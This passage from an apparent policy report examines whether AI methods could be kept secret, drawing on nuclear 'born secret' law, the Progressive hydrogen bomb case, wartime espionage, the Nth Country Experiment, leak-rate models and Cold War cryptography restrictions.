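Walker argues that Bothe's mistake did not mislead the project. Hanle found boron and cadmium, two strong absorbers of neutrons, in Bothe's graphite and told Army Ordnance, the office in charge. Officials there knew that purer graphite could work, but thought it would cost too much to make, and they could get heavy water from a plant in occupied Norway. Walker traces the story of the fatal error to Werner Heisenberg, the project's best-known physicist, who promoted it after learning that the Americans had succeeded with graphite.

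Park, Herzele and Koeth (2024), in *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations*, reanalysed the measurements. They give absorption, which reflects how likely a nucleus is to capture a neutron, in millibarns. Boron is roughly 200,000 times as absorbent as carbon, so a few parts per million of boron noticeably increase graphite's absorption.

| Material | Wartime figure (millibarns) | Corrected figure | Impurities, as equivalent boron (parts per million) |
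|---|---|---|---|
| German graphite tested by Bothe | 9.2 | 7.7 | 6.6 |
| Ordinary US graphite (AGX) | 6.7 | 5.5 | 3.4 |
| US graphite from purer coke (Speer) | 5.5 | 4.5 | 1.9 |
| US reactor graphite (AGOT) | 5.0 | 4.1 | 1.4 |
| Pure carbon | 7.5 (Bothe), 3.0 then 4.9 (US) | 3.2 | 0 |

Both sides calculated absorption from how far neutrons travelled through the graphite and how often carbon scattered them. They used too low a value for scattering, which made their absorption figures about 20% too high. Bothe also burned some graphite and measured the ash, to separate the effect of impurities from that of carbon. He did not know that much of the boron escaped during burning, so he attributed the boron's absorption to carbon. Fermi ran the same test within two weeks of Bothe and was just as puzzled by the missing boron.

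Fermi's 1940 figure of 3.0 was close to the true value, but Park and colleagues think he reached it through an experimental error. They attribute the later American success mainly to an unusually pure petroleum coke from Pennsylvania, which made better graphite. In May 1942 a test pile with this graphite reached a multiplication factor of 0.995, meaning each generation of fissions was 99.5% as large as the one before. A chain reaction needs a factor of at least 1, which Fermi's team achieved that December with a larger pile and even purer graphite. Germany had stopped receiving American petroleum coke in January 1940.

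Walker calls Bothe's conclusion erroneous, while Park and colleagues think Bothe was right that the graphite Germany could make was impractical. Both agree that the army knew about the impurities and made a reasonable choice. Heisenberg had already predicted a value of 3.0 for pure carbon, so an American paper confirming it in 1940 would have led the Germans to suspect impurities. Hanle identified the problem anyway in April 1941. Secrecy probably delayed this discovery by less than a year, and publication would not have given Germany cleaner coke. Publishing the figure might have mattered more in Britain and the Soviet Union, where, Weart notes, physicists also gave carbon little attention at first.

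Withholding Turner's paper did not keep the idea of plutonium from other countries either. In Germany, Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker worked out that a reactor could make nuclear explosives, as Walker recounts. In Britain, John Cockcroft suggested investigating plutonium in December 1940.

### What Flerov inferred from the silence

The sudden lack of papers alerted a Soviet physicist, Georgy Flerov, to the American project. He had been trying without success to persuade colleagues and officials to restart nuclear research, which had stopped when Germany invaded in 1941. According to a New York Review of Books review of a history by David Holloway, Flerov then noticed that American journals were publishing no new papers on nuclear physics. He correctly concluded that the Americans had a secret project, and in April 1942 he wrote to Stalin urging a Soviet one.

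Stalin began a small programme in late 1942 or early 1943. The Wilson Center, a US research institute, attributes this to pressure from Soviet scientists and to intelligence reports about the British and American work. Flerov's letter may therefore have added little to what Soviet spies had already reported, and the *Review* calls its separate effect unclear. His inference was still correct, and making it required only access to a library.

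The Americans made little effort to conceal that they were withholding research. TIME reported during the war that the National Academy of Sciences and the National Research Council had announced "voluntary censorship" of all US scientific publications, and that the *Physical Review* had so little to print that it now appeared once a month instead of twice. To disguise the gap, physicists would have had to keep writing harmless papers on fission when most of them were busy with war work.

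## US law that makes nuclear information secret from its creation

In 1946 Congress replaced the physicists' voluntary scheme with the Atomic Energy Act. The Act created a civilian Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) to take over the bomb project. It also created Restricted Data, the category of nuclear information that is "born secret", meaning secret from the moment it exists. This is the closest American precedent for a law that would make AI methods secret as soon as somebody thinks of them.

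### What the law covers

A second Atomic Energy Act, passed in 1954, let private companies into nuclear power but kept the secrecy rule almost unchanged. According to the CIA's *Excerpts from the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, as Amended* (1982), Restricted Data means "all data concerning" three subjects:

- the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons
- the production of special nuclear material, chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium
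- the use of that material to produce energy

Under the definition, all data on these subjects is secret until the government declassifies it or otherwise removes it from the category.

The phrase "born secret", which does not appear in the Act, describes how the government reads the Act's definition of Restricted Data. The definition has no condition about who produced the data or where they got it, so a physicist with no security clearance could create Restricted Data on paper without realising it. In 1976 John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate, designed an atomic bomb from public information. The government then classified his work and made it illegal to distribute, according to *AI "Born Secret"?*, an analysis by Princeton researchers Zhang and Henderson.

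The Act punishes people for communicating Restricted Data, not for discovering it. Someone who communicates it intending to injure the United States or help a foreign nation can go to prison for life, and the 1946 Act allowed the death penalty. Someone who only has "reason to believe" that the data will have that effect faces up to ten years. The Attorney General can also ask a court for an injunction against anyone about to break the law, which allows prior restraint.

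### How officials apply a very broad definition

The Department of Energy, which inherited the AEC's weapons work in 1977, decides what to release. Under the U.S. Code's *Classification and declassification of Restricted Data*, it must continuously review this data and declassify any whose publication would not pose an "undue risk to the common defense and security". It and the Defense Department jointly decide on data about the military use of nuclear weapons, and the president settles disagreements. The two departments can also move such data into the ordinary classification system and later move weapon design information back.

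Officials could not apply "all data concerning" atomic weapons literally, because the phrase would cover the contents of any newspaper article on the subject. They rely on classification guides, which break the subject into specific topics and give each a level of secrecy. A guide might classify the mass and shape of a certain material in warheads, but not the fact that warheads contain it. A reviewer checks a document against the guide topic by topic and marks it accordingly. The Department of Energy (2021) also publishes a list of subject areas and markings that can signal Restricted Data, which helps reviewers who are not weapons experts.

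People inside the system rely on guides to apply the law, but a private author usually cannot consult them because many are classified. The author can ask the department, but then officials know about the work and can try to stop it.

### The hydrogen bomb article

The editors of *The Progressive*, a political magazine in Wisconsin, consulted the Energy Department in February 1979. They had commissioned Howard Morland, a freelance writer, to explain how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had pieced the design together from public material and interviews with scientists and department employees. He and the editors wanted to show that secrecy gave Americans a false sense of security and kept them out of an important debate.

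The managing editor sent the department a copy of the article on 27 February and asked it to check the technical details. Officials replied within days that a significant portion was Restricted Data and offered to help rewrite it. The magazine decided to publish the article unchanged, so the government sued.

The government's lawyers accepted that some of the material was public. They argued that the article also contained a core of unpublished information, and that combining scattered concepts could be dangerous even if each was already available. Hans Bethe, a Nobel laureate who had worked on the wartime bomb, testified in writing that the public literature did not reveal the design Morland described. The defence replied that any diligent person could find the information, and that the government was seeking peacetime censorship based on conjecture.

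In *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979), Judge Robert Warren sided with the government. He found that some of the article's key concepts were not public, and he thought that even selecting and combining the public parts had taken skill. He compared Morland to the physicist G. I. Taylor, who had calculated the power of the first nuclear explosion from a magazine photograph.

Warren thought the article might help a medium-sized country avoid dead ends in developing a hydrogen bomb. He did not think it would let anyone build one in a basement, since that takes a large industry and many scientists. He cited the French physicists of the late 1930s as an example of how long people can miss a simple idea. Their equations did not fully account for neutrons from one fission causing further fissions, and by his account nobody noticed for about a year.

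The strongest precedent against the government was the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, in which the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from printing a secret history of the Vietnam War. Warren found that case different because the Vietnam study was about past events, the government had shown little harm beyond embarrassment, and no specific statute had prohibited publication. He added that he would have granted an injunction against Morland's article even without the Atomic Energy Act, because the harm would be direct, immediate and irreparable.

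Warren based his decision on a "disparity of risk". If he wrongly stopped the article, he would violate the magazine's rights, but somebody could later correct the mistake. If he wrongly allowed it, he "could pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all". This argument depends almost entirely on how bad the worst outcome is. If nuclear war is a million times worse than censoring an article, then a one-in-a-million chance of causing it is enough to justify censorship. Warren never estimated that chance. He found only that the article could help some countries get a hydrogen bomb sooner. Many arguments for suppressing AI research have the same structure, so they need an estimate of how much a given paper would raise the risk.

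Warren first offered the two sides mediation by a panel of two weapons scientists, two media representatives and a lawyer. They did not agree to it, and on 26 March he issued a preliminary injunction. As far as he knew, no American court had ever restrained a publication in this way.

His published findings also helped confirm the secret by describing Morland's article as more "comprehensive, accurate, and detailed" than anything in the public literature. A foreign weapons designer who read the findings would have known the article was worth obtaining.

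### How the case ended

The injunction covered only the magazine, its staff and Morland. In a June talk recorded by Minnesota Public Radio (MPR, 1979), *The Progressive*'s editor, Erwin Knoll, said that Joe Manning, a reporter at the *Milwaukee Sentinel*, had spent a week in public libraries and written a similar article without contacting the magazine. Knoll said the defence used Manning's article as evidence in its appeal, but the court order prevented him from even saying whether Manning had got the design right.

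Charles Hansen, a computer programmer in California who had followed the case, then wrote a long letter to a US senator describing the bomb. A small Wisconsin newspaper, the *Madison Press Connection*, printed it on 16 September 1979. The government dropped its case the next day, and *The Progressive* ran Morland's article in November, as MTSU's *United States v. Progressive Inc* recounts. Before then, the basic design had stayed out of print for more than 25 years.

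The suit had delayed one article by about six months and made people much more curious about its subject. A government can enforce an injunction against a known publisher, but it is much harder to stop everyone else from looking in a library, especially after they learn from a lawsuit that there is something to find.

The case ended before the appeals court decided whether Congress can make a private citizen's own ideas secret. Warren's ruling does not bind other courts, but the statute is still in force.

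The best argument for the doctrine is that, if secrecy began only when an official classified a discovery, a private researcher could publish it before the official had heard of it, and nobody can make a published weapon design secret again. Congress also limited the rule to a few subjects connected with an exceptionally destructive weapon.

People can break the law without being able to know its limits. The "reason to believe" requirement should protect them, but Zhang and Henderson argue that Warren weakened it by treating it as met once he had found the information potentially harmful. The Energy Department had also warned the editors before the suit, which made it hard for them to claim ignorance. An author who consults the government may therefore be in a worse legal position than one who publishes without asking.

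### Laser fusion at KMS

Some companies have worked under the doctrine without going to court. The best-documented case is KMS Fusion, a Michigan company that tried in the early 1970s to produce electricity by nuclear fusion. In *Interview of Keith Brueckner* (2008), the historian Alex Wellerstein recorded the recollections of the physicist who led the company's research.

Fusion joins light atomic nuclei and releases energy. At a conference in Novosibirsk in 1968, Brueckner heard researchers from several countries describe using lasers to heat fusion fuel. He then got an AEC grant to study the idea. In his computer model, the laser vaporised the outside of a small sphere of fuel, and the resulting pressure crushed the rest, which made fusion much easier. He said he had not expected this result. A hydrogen bomb also compresses its fusion fuel, using radiation from a fission bomb. Brueckner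 knew this because he had been a consultant at Los Alamos in 1953.

Brueckner took the idea to KMS Industries, the parent company, where he was already a consultant. In 1969 AEC officials told him that the work was classified and he had to stop. He and the company's head, Keeve Siegel, appealed to the commission. Its chairman, Glenn Seaborg, whose own plutonium paper had gone unpublished for five years, let them continue under security rules. Brueckner remembered the AEC as strict but fair and thought it had delayed the company by only a few months. Wellerstein notes that letters from the time give a less friendly impression.

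The secrecy caused other problems. Mehlhorn (2024) describes a classified laser fusion programme that the government's Livermore laboratory in California had started by 1963. Brueckner said he had not known about it, and a Los Alamos scientist accused him of stealing the idea. Brueckner denied this, but acknowledged that his knowledge of the hydrogen bomb might have influenced his designs. A classification officer would have had little chance of tracing the idea's origin if Brueckner himself could not be sure of it.

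In 1972 Livermore scientists published a paper on laser compression in *Nature*. Brueckner was upset because it contained material that the rules had prevented him from publishing. The AEC funded Livermore and decided what Livermore's private competitor could say. An AI agency that classified methods while running its own research programme would have the same conflict of interest.

KMS announced in 1974 that it had produced neutrons from fusion, and promised electricity for the grid within ten years. Brueckner's early calculations had suggested that a kilojoule of laser energy could ignite the fuel, but that estimate was too low by a factor of about a thousand. Secrecy may have made the error harder to find, since outside physicists could not examine the details, but it does not seem to have been the main reason the company failed.

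Parts of laser fusion research stayed classified long after the company's prospects had faded. A patent application that Brueckner filed in July 1970 did not lead to a patent until October 1981. The Energy Department did not declassify significant parts of Livermore's laser fusion work until December 1993, according to *Veil of Secrecy is Lifted from Parts of Livermore's Laser Fusion Program* (Physics Today, 1994). Researchers in Japan and Germany, who had been working on the same problem, could then see more of the American results.

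KMS is not a pure case of private discovery, because Brueckner had held a security clearance and received government money for the first calculations.

### SILEX

The Australian company Silex Systems developed SILEX, a process that enriches uranium by using lasers to separate its isotopes. The US government worried that a laser enrichment plant might be small and hard to detect. An American enrichment company licensed the process in 1996, and the US and Australian governments signed an agreement on its development in 1999. In 2001 the Energy Department determined that some of the privately produced information about SILEX was Restricted Data.

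Work on the process continued in secret, and in 2012 US regulators licensed a commercial plant to use it. The company had good reason to cooperate because it wanted access to the American market, just as KMS had needed the AEC's permission. *The Progressive*, which needed only to be left alone, fought the government. Under a born-secret law for AI, large companies that depend on government contracts and export licences would probably behave more like KMS and Silex. Academics and independent programmers would have less to lose by acting like Morland or Hansen.

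### What a similar law for AI would need

*AI Policy Levers* (Fischer, Leung and colleagues, 2021) reviewed ten ways the US government could influence AI research. It ranked a born-secret law last and described it as very unlikely unless national security concerns rose substantially. Such concerns have since risen. *NSA AI cryptography curbs* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by December 2026 the National Security Agency was considering security clearances for people who use AI in cryptography.

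A similar law for AI would still face the practical obstacles that Fischer and colleagues describe. By 1946 the government had funded nuclear research and was already keeping it secret, so the Atomic Energy Act mostly preserved existing secrecy. But private companies lead AI research, and the field has a strong tradition of open, international publication. Fischer and colleagues expect that researchers would challenge the law under the First Amendment, and that companies would sue over their losses or consider leaving the country.

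To pass a similar law for AI, Congress would first need to define the information it covers. The nuclear definition is broad, but it refers to physical things such as weapons, plutonium and enriched uranium. A comparable phrase for AI, such as "all data concerning the training of highly capable AI systems", would cover much of statistics, optimisation and chip engineering. Almost everything in those fields would be secret until an official released it. The narrower definitions in MIRI's draft treaty avoid some of this, but they rely on words like "significant", which an author would have to interpret without seeing the official guide.

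The law would also need an agency able to write those guides and keep them current. The AEC could draw on the scientists who had built the bomb, but an AI agency would have to recruit experts from the companies it regulated. Because the field changes quickly, a guide that took two decades to catch up, as one did in laser fusion, would be useless. Officials could classify too little and let dangerous methods spread, or classify too much and stop ordinary software work.

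Papers from KMS suggest that it could employ only US citizens on its fusion project. A similar rule for AI would exclude many researchers at American companies, and some would take their tacit knowledge to laboratories abroad. An American law would not stop those laboratories from publishing methods that were secret in the US, so other countries would need equivalent laws.

Finally, the government would need to defend the law in court. Warren accepted prior restraint because he thought publishing a bomb design would cause direct and immediate harm. Such harm would be hard to show for a training algorithm.

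Even a secrecy law that overcame these problems would not stop AI research. Congress did not intend the Atomic Energy Act to end work on nuclear weapons, and American laboratories designed thousands of them under its secrecy rules.

### Did officials threaten to classify mathematics?

Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist who invests in AI companies, said in July 2024 that Biden administration officials had threatened similar secrecy for mathematics. As quoted by Fortune (2024), he said the officials had claimed that whole areas of physics were classified in the nuclear era and "that research vanished", and that they would do the same to "any area of math that we think is leading in a bad direction". Andreessen called the quotation verbatim.

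The podcast host Bari Weiss later asked Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, about Andreessen's account of the administration's plans in an interview covered by Fox Business' *ChatGPT CEO talks Elon Musk feud, criticizes Biden admin AI regulation*. Altman disputed the account and said he had heard of no such plan in his own meetings with the administration, according to TechCrunch. This is some evidence against an established policy, but an official may still have said something similar to Andreessen.

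In March 2026 David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, posted "True" in response to a video of Andreessen's remarks, as the conservative campaign group MRC Free Speech America (2026) reported. Sacks was endorsing a broader claim that Biden officials had tried to centralise control of AI. He had not worked for that administration, so his post adds little evidence about what its officials said in a private meeting. An official may well have made an offhand comparison with nuclear secrecy, but the public evidence does not show that anyone planned to act on it.

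Livermore continued its laser fusion research in secret, while scientists in France, Italy and the Soviet Union worked on related ideas. If officials did say that classified physics vanished, they were wrong. Classification limited who could see the American work and probably slowed some of it.

### Proposals since 2025

Recent proposals mostly apply nuclear secrecy law to what AI systems reveal about weapons, not to AI methods. Zhang and Henderson argue that the Act may already cover an AI model that explains how to build a nuclear weapon. A model trained entirely on public text could combine scattered facts much as Morland did, and its developer might not know it could. Warren's reasoning suggests the result could still be Restricted Data.

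Zhang and Henderson distinguish between two ways of releasing a model. A company that runs a model on its own computers can filter the model's answers, so perhaps only particular answers would be secret. If a company publishes the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, users can remove the safeguards and nobody can recall the copies. The weights themselves might then be born secret. Zhang and Henderson want the government to set clear thresholds and tell developers how to test their models before release.

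The ATOMIC Act, a bill introduced in July 2026, would provide some of that testing. It would have the Energy Department's national laboratories check advanced models for risks such as producing sensitive nuclear information or getting around their safeguards (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Reps. Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy Introduces the ATOMIC Act*, 2026).

Zhang and Henderson also doubt that controlling information will work for much longer. They suggest that if ordinary people can use AI to reconstruct nuclear secrets, governments may do better to concentrate on later steps. For nuclear weapons, those steps include getting plutonium or enriched uranium, which remain hard to make even with a good design. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, argues that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy. This analogy is limited because a bomb builder who reads a leaked design still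 has to find several kilograms of plutonium, whereas a leaked training method can itself reduce the number of chips a developer needs.

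## How long bomb designs and cipher methods stayed secret

A ban on AI research would need dangerous methods to stay hidden for as long as the ban lasted. Few technical secrets have lasted decades once a capable rival was looking for the same thing. The table shows how long one party had each secret before another party had it too. For working bombs, this is the time between the two parties' first tests.

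| Secret | First holder | Next holder | Interval | Main route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plans of the plutonium bomb | US, tested July 1945 | Soviet Union, October 1945 | 3 months | Espionage |
| Working fission bomb | US, July 1945 | Soviet Union, August 1949 | 4.1 years | Espionage and own research |
| Two-stage hydrogen bomb | US, November 1952 | Soviet Union, November 1955 | 3.1 years | Mostly independent invention |
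| Two-stage hydrogen bomb | US, November 1952 | Britain, November 1957 | 5.0 years | Mostly independent invention |
| Two-stage hydrogen bomb | US, November 1952 | China, December 1966 | 14.2 years | Independent invention |
| Two-stage hydrogen bomb | US, November 1952 | France, August 1968 | 15.8 years | Independent invention, with a British hint |
| Centrifuges for enriching uranium | Urenco, a European company, early 1970s | Pakistan, 1975 | A few years at most | Theft by A. Q. Khan, who worked for a subcontractor |
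| Idea of public-key cryptography | GCHQ, a British intelligence agency, January 1970 | Diffie and Hellman, June 1976 | 6.4 years | Independent invention |
| Public-key cipher using large primes | GCHQ, November 1973 | Rivest, Shamir and Adleman, April 1977 | 3.4 years | Independent invention |
| Differential cryptanalysis, a way to break ciphers | IBM and the US National Security Agency (NSA), by 1974 | Academic cryptographers, about 1990 | About 16 years | Independent invention |

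The list can include only secrets that eventually came out, so it probably makes secrecy look weaker than it is. When two academics asked a member of IBM's team whether differential cryptanalysis was the strongest attack the team had known, he refused to answer, so the team may have known a stronger one that never came out.

### Soviet spies in the bomb project

According to OSTI's *Espionage and the Manhattan Project*, a US Energy Department history, Soviet intelligence first heard in September 1941 about British and American plans for a bomb. American security officers kept German and Japanese spies out of the project, but they had less success against the Soviet Union, which could draw on many communist sympathisers in Britain and the United States.

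Three Soviet sources worked at Los Alamos at the same time: Klaus Fuchs, a physicist with the British team; Theodore Hall, an American physicist; and David Greenglass, an army machinist. None knew that the other two were spying. Most of the project's spies volunteered out of conviction, so checking staff for debts or sudden wealth would have missed them. In the summer of 1944, a stranger left a package of secret papers at the Soviet consulate in New York, and Soviet intelligence never learned who it was.

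Lavrenti Beria, the head of the Soviet bomb programme, received a detailed plan of the plutonium bomb in October 1945, three months after the first American test, according to Atomic Archive's *The Soviet Program Takes Root*. The Soviet Union took almost four more years to explode a nearly identical bomb. Its scientists had to build reactors, produce plutonium and check the stolen figures.

OSTI estimates that spying saved the Soviet Union at least 12 to 18 months. If so, perfect security would have delayed the first Soviet test until late 1950 or early 1951 at the earliest, and the American monopoly would have lasted five or six years instead of four. Yuli Khariton, who led the Soviet design work, objected to giving spies the main credit. *The Khariton version*, which he wrote with his colleague Smirnov, argues that Soviet physicists were responsible for the bomb. The two accounts are compatible,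 because a country that copies a design can still have most of the work left to do.

### Four more hydrogen bombs

In 1951, Edward Teller and Stanislaw Ulam came up with the American two-stage design for a hydrogen bomb, in which a fission bomb compresses and ignites separate fusion fuel. Fuchs had left Los Alamos in 1946, so he could not have passed it on. Soviet physicists first tried a layered bomb, which they tested in 1953, and worked out the two-stage design in early 1954.

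German Goncharov, who worked on the Soviet weapon, wrote that his country had been four years behind the Americans and caught up by 1955 (Goncharov, in *Thermonuclear Milestones*). The dates support his main point, though as a participant he had reason to stress his colleagues' originality. The Soviet team did get a valuable hint from the American test of 1952, which showed that a far more powerful bomb was possible. Andrei Sakharov, one of the team's leading physicists, also hoped to analyse fallout from that test, but a chemist accidentally poured the sample down the drain.

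The Chinese and French intervals are long mostly because those countries started late. China went from its first fission bomb to a full-scale hydrogen bomb in two years and eight months, while the United States had taken more than seven years and France took eight and a half. Veterans of the French programme recalled that a colleague had proposed the right idea in 1967, but that others took it seriously only after a British official indicated it was correct. Secrecy worked much better against the American public than against the states it was meant to hold back, since four foreign governments had already tested the design by the time *The Progressive* described it in 1979.

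### Secret discoveries in cryptography

Cryptography is a better guide than bombs to how long AI methods might stay secret, because using a new cipher doesn't require a scarce material like plutonium. Until the 1970s, two people who wanted to exchange coded messages first had to share a secret key. Public-key cryptography lets a recipient publish the key that encrypts messages and keep the key that decrypts them private.

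James Ellis of GCHQ was the first to think of public-key encryption. In *The history of Non-Secret Encryption*, he recalls that everyone, including him, had thought it plainly impossible, so nobody had a reason to look for it. He changed his mind after reading a 1944 telephone company report, which suggested that the recipient of a call could hide the caller's voice by adding noise to the line, then subtract the same noise from what they received. Ellis realised that a recipient could take part in the encryption. One night in bed, he proved within a few minutes that the same thing was possible in principle for written messages.

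His colleague Clifford Cocks found a practical method in 1973:

1. The recipient chooses two large prime numbers, P and Q, and sends their product, N.
2. The sender turns the message into a number, raises it to the power N, divides the result by N and sends back the remainder.
3. The recipient uses P and Q to recover the message. An eavesdropper knows only N, and would have to work out which two primes produced it.

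With the small primes P = 5 and Q = 7, N is 35 and the message 2 becomes 18. The recipient raises 18 to the fifth power, divides by 7 and gets a remainder of 2. Real systems use primes hundreds of digits long, but the method can still be written out on half a page. Three researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology published a close variant in April 1977 without knowing of Cocks's work.

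A third GCHQ mathematician, Malcolm Williamson, devised a way for two people to agree on a secret key over an open line. He wrote it up in August 1976. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published essentially the same method that November.

GCHQ did not reveal until 1997 that it had been first. By then, the method had been public for two decades, and the only remaining secret was who deserved the credit. There is still confusion about this. NSA's *Clifford Cocks, James Ellis, and Malcolm Williamson*, a page honouring all three, credits Ellis with the 1973 system, but Ellis credits Cocks and says his own number theory was too weak for the task.

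The 16-year secret concerned the Data Encryption Standard (DES), a cipher that IBM designed and the US government adopted in 1977. In differential cryptanalysis, an attacker has a machine encrypt pairs of messages that differ in a known way, and follows how the difference changes inside the cipher. Both messages use the same unknown key, so mixing in the key doesn't change the difference between them. Some final differences are more likely than others, and with enough pairs these patterns reveal the key.

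Coppersmith (1994), in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks*, explains that his team at IBM knew about differential cryptanalysis by 1974 and designed DES to resist it. After discussions with the NSA, IBM did not publish its reasons for the design, because they would have revealed an attack that worked on many other ciphers. Academics rediscovered the attack in stages between 1988 and 1990.

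The secrecy led many people to suspect that IBM was hiding a deliberate weakness in DES, when it was actually hiding the cipher's resistance to differential cryptanalysis. It also meant that other designers kept producing ciphers without knowing about this attack. In *Differential Cryptanalysis of the Data Encryption Standard*, Biham and Shamir (1993) applied the attack to versions of several of these ciphers, including FEAL and LOKI.

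It is not clear why this secret lasted so much longer than GCHQ's, since outsiders could study the whole cipher from 1977 and worked out several of IBM's design rules from it. One likely reason is that few academics were trying to break ciphers in the 1970s. If that is the reason, a government could not expect a secret to last as long in a field as large as AI.

### The Nth Country Experiment

The Livermore laboratory ran an experiment from 1964 to 1967 to find out whether a few capable physicists could design a fission bomb without access to secrets. *Summary Report of the Nth Country Experiment* (Frank, 1967) describes how the experiment worked. The "Nth country" was whichever state might next want a bomb.

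David Dobson and David Pipkorn, who had just finished their doctorates, started half-time in May 1964. Robert Selden, an army officer with a physics doctorate, joined in March 1965. None of them had worked on weapons. Dobson had never taken a course in nuclear physics, and Selden did not remember hearing of implosion, the technique of squeezing the bomb's core with explosives.

The physicists could use any unclassified source. If they needed a calculation or an experiment, they sent a written request to a committee of senior laboratory staff, who did the calculation or supplied the result the experiment would have given. The team could not discuss its ideas with anyone else. Because of the born-secret rule, they also had to treat their own deductions from public books as classified.

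The team chose a plutonium implosion bomb over a simpler uranium design, partly because the harder problem appealed to them. They had their final design by April 1966 and kept checking it and writing it up until the end of the year. The project took about three person-years. They believed the bomb would work without a test, and said they could have finished a uranium bomb much sooner.

Two Livermore physicists reviewed the design using better computer programs. They disagreed with some of the team's figures and thought the team was too confident about the size of the explosion. The government removed the overall verdict from the declassified report, but members of the team later told journalists that the bomb would have worked, with a force similar to that of the Hiroshima bomb.

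The result is good evidence that by the mid-1960s secrecy no longer protected the basic physics of fission bombs. The team noted two advantages it had over wartime Los Alamos: it knew that a bomb was possible, and it had twenty years of later publications on explosives, shock waves and reactors.

The experiment does not show that three people could have built the bomb. The rules let them assume they had any material in any shape, so they did not have to produce or machine plutonium. Expert weapons staff also supplied the committee's answers, whereas a new nuclear state would have had to run its own experiments and might have got some wrong. But a real project would have had more people, working full-time and free to talk to each other.

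The team saw no way to design a reliable hydrogen bomb without testing. But they were not surprised by China's rapid progress, and in December 1966 they predicted that China might test one within about a year. China tested the principle two weeks after that prediction and a full-scale bomb in June 1967.

### Grimes's model of leaks

David Grimes, a physicist, wanted to show that large conspiracies, such as a faked moon landing, would soon come to light. Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, assumes that each person who knows a secret has the same small chance p of exposing it each year, whether on purpose or by accident. If N people know, the chance that the secret is out after t years is

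L = 1 − e^(−tφ), where φ = 1 − (1 − p)^N.

He estimated p from three scandals that insiders exposed: the NSA's internet surveillance, the Tuskegee study (in which American doctors left men with syphilis untreated), and bad forensic science at the FBI. The lowest of the three estimates was 4.09 in a million per person per year.

For a secret held by 10,000 people, (1 − 0.00000409)^10,000 is about 0.960, so φ is 0.040 a year. The chance of exposure reaches one half when t = 0.693/0.0401, or 17.3 years. The estimate of p is very uncertain, so this half-life offers only some support for a research ban.

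The 4.09 figure comes from the NSA case, where Grimes counted all 30,000 employees as knowing about the surveillance for six years. He chose high numbers to be generous to the conspirators. If only 1,000 people knew, the same calculation makes p thirty times higher, and the half-life for 10,000 people falls to about one year. Grimes acknowledges that studying only exposed secrets raises the estimate of p.

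The formula also has a mathematical flaw. Because φ can never exceed 1, the expected number of leaks never exceeds one a year, even if millions of people know the secret. Replacing φ with N × p would remove this limit. The change makes little difference for 10,000 people, but for the 411,000 people in the moon-landing example it cuts the time to a 95% chance of exposure from 3.7 years to 1.8. *Correction* (Grimes, 2016) fixed a different error, which affects only cases where the number of people changes over time.

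A more serious problem for technical secrets is that Grimes's model covers only insiders making a secret public. Spies try to keep both the public and the secret's owners from learning of a leak. Los Alamos had about 7,100 scientists and other staff at the end of the war, and at least three of them had passed secrets to the Soviet Union in little more than two years. That is roughly 200 spies per million staff per year, about fifty times the leak rate Grimes used.

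The model also leaves out the chance of outsiders reinventing an idea, which does not depend on how many insiders there are. If fifty people at GCHQ knew about public-key cryptography, the formula gives the secret a half-life of more than 3,000 years, but outsiders published the idea after six years.

Suppose outsiders working on the same problem have about a one in ten chance of solving it each year. Adding this to Grimes's leak rate cuts the half-life of the 10,000-person secret from 17 years to five. Reducing the number of insiders from 10,000 to 100 raises the half-life only to about seven years. Tighter security would do little to keep banned AI methods secret unless the ban also reduced the number of people looking for them.

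### Skills that nobody wrote down

The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi made the best-known case that knowledge can be lost, in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995). They interviewed American weapons designers and concluded that designing a bomb takes judgement as well as physics. Computer programs only approximate an explosion, and designers learn from experience when to trust them. If countries stopped designing and testing weapons, and the last experienced designers retired without training successors, the skill would disappear. A later generation would have to reinvent it, even if they had the old documents.

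They pointed out that countries that followed the United States often took longer than the original project, despite knowing that a bomb was possible. Britain had sent scientists to Los Alamos, but its first test still came almost six years after it decided, in January 1947, to build a bomb. This delay does not by itself show that skill was the obstacle, because Britain was also short of money and had to build its own reactors.

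A clearer case is Fogbank, a classified warhead material that the United States last made in the 1980s and needed again in the 2000s. The government had kept few records of the process, and nearly all the staff who knew it had left. Making the material again took years and tens of millions of dollars, but the engineers succeeded, so the lost skill only delayed production.

Centrifuges also depend heavily on practical skill, since their rotors spin very fast and small faults can destroy them. Khan brought home designs and lists of suppliers in 1975, and Pakistan enriched its first uranium about three years later. His network later sold centrifuge technology to Libya, which had trained few specialists. Libya gave up its programme in 2003 before it had a working plant.

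Tacit knowledge therefore protects the parts of a technology that people have to make, adjust and test by hand. It gives little protection to an idea that fits on a page, like Cocks's cipher, or to computer code, which can work for someone who does not understand it. AI may weaken the protection further. *Using AI for Weapons Development* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a report by the AI company Anthropic that a group in Yemen had used the company's model instead of software engineers to write missile guidance programs.

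Training an AI model takes both hands-on skill and knowledge that can be written down. Keeping a training run going on tens of thousands of chips takes practice, and people would get little of it under a long ban. Better training methods are mostly equations and code, which a newcomer could still try out on a small machine.

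## US attempts to restrict cryptography research and code, 1975–2000

While GCHQ was still keeping its discovery of public-key cryptography secret, American academics published the same ideas. The NSA, which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, then spent several years trying to slow their research. No born-secret law covered ciphers, so officials relied on research grants, patent law, arms export rules and persuasion. By the 1990s they had mostly given up on controlling papers and were trying to control software.

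### The 1977 letter

The NSA's first dispute with academics was over research funding. In 1975 it claimed that it alone could fund research on cryptography, according to *Public Cryptography, Arms Export Controls, and the First Amendment* (Pierce, 1984). *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (Wallerstein, 1982) recounts that lawyers at the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of America's academic research, found no basis for this claim.

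Corrigan-Gibbs (2014) quotes an internal NSA history showing that the agency regarded Diffie and Hellman's 1976 method as classified, although it accepted that the two Stanford researchers had not used any secret information.

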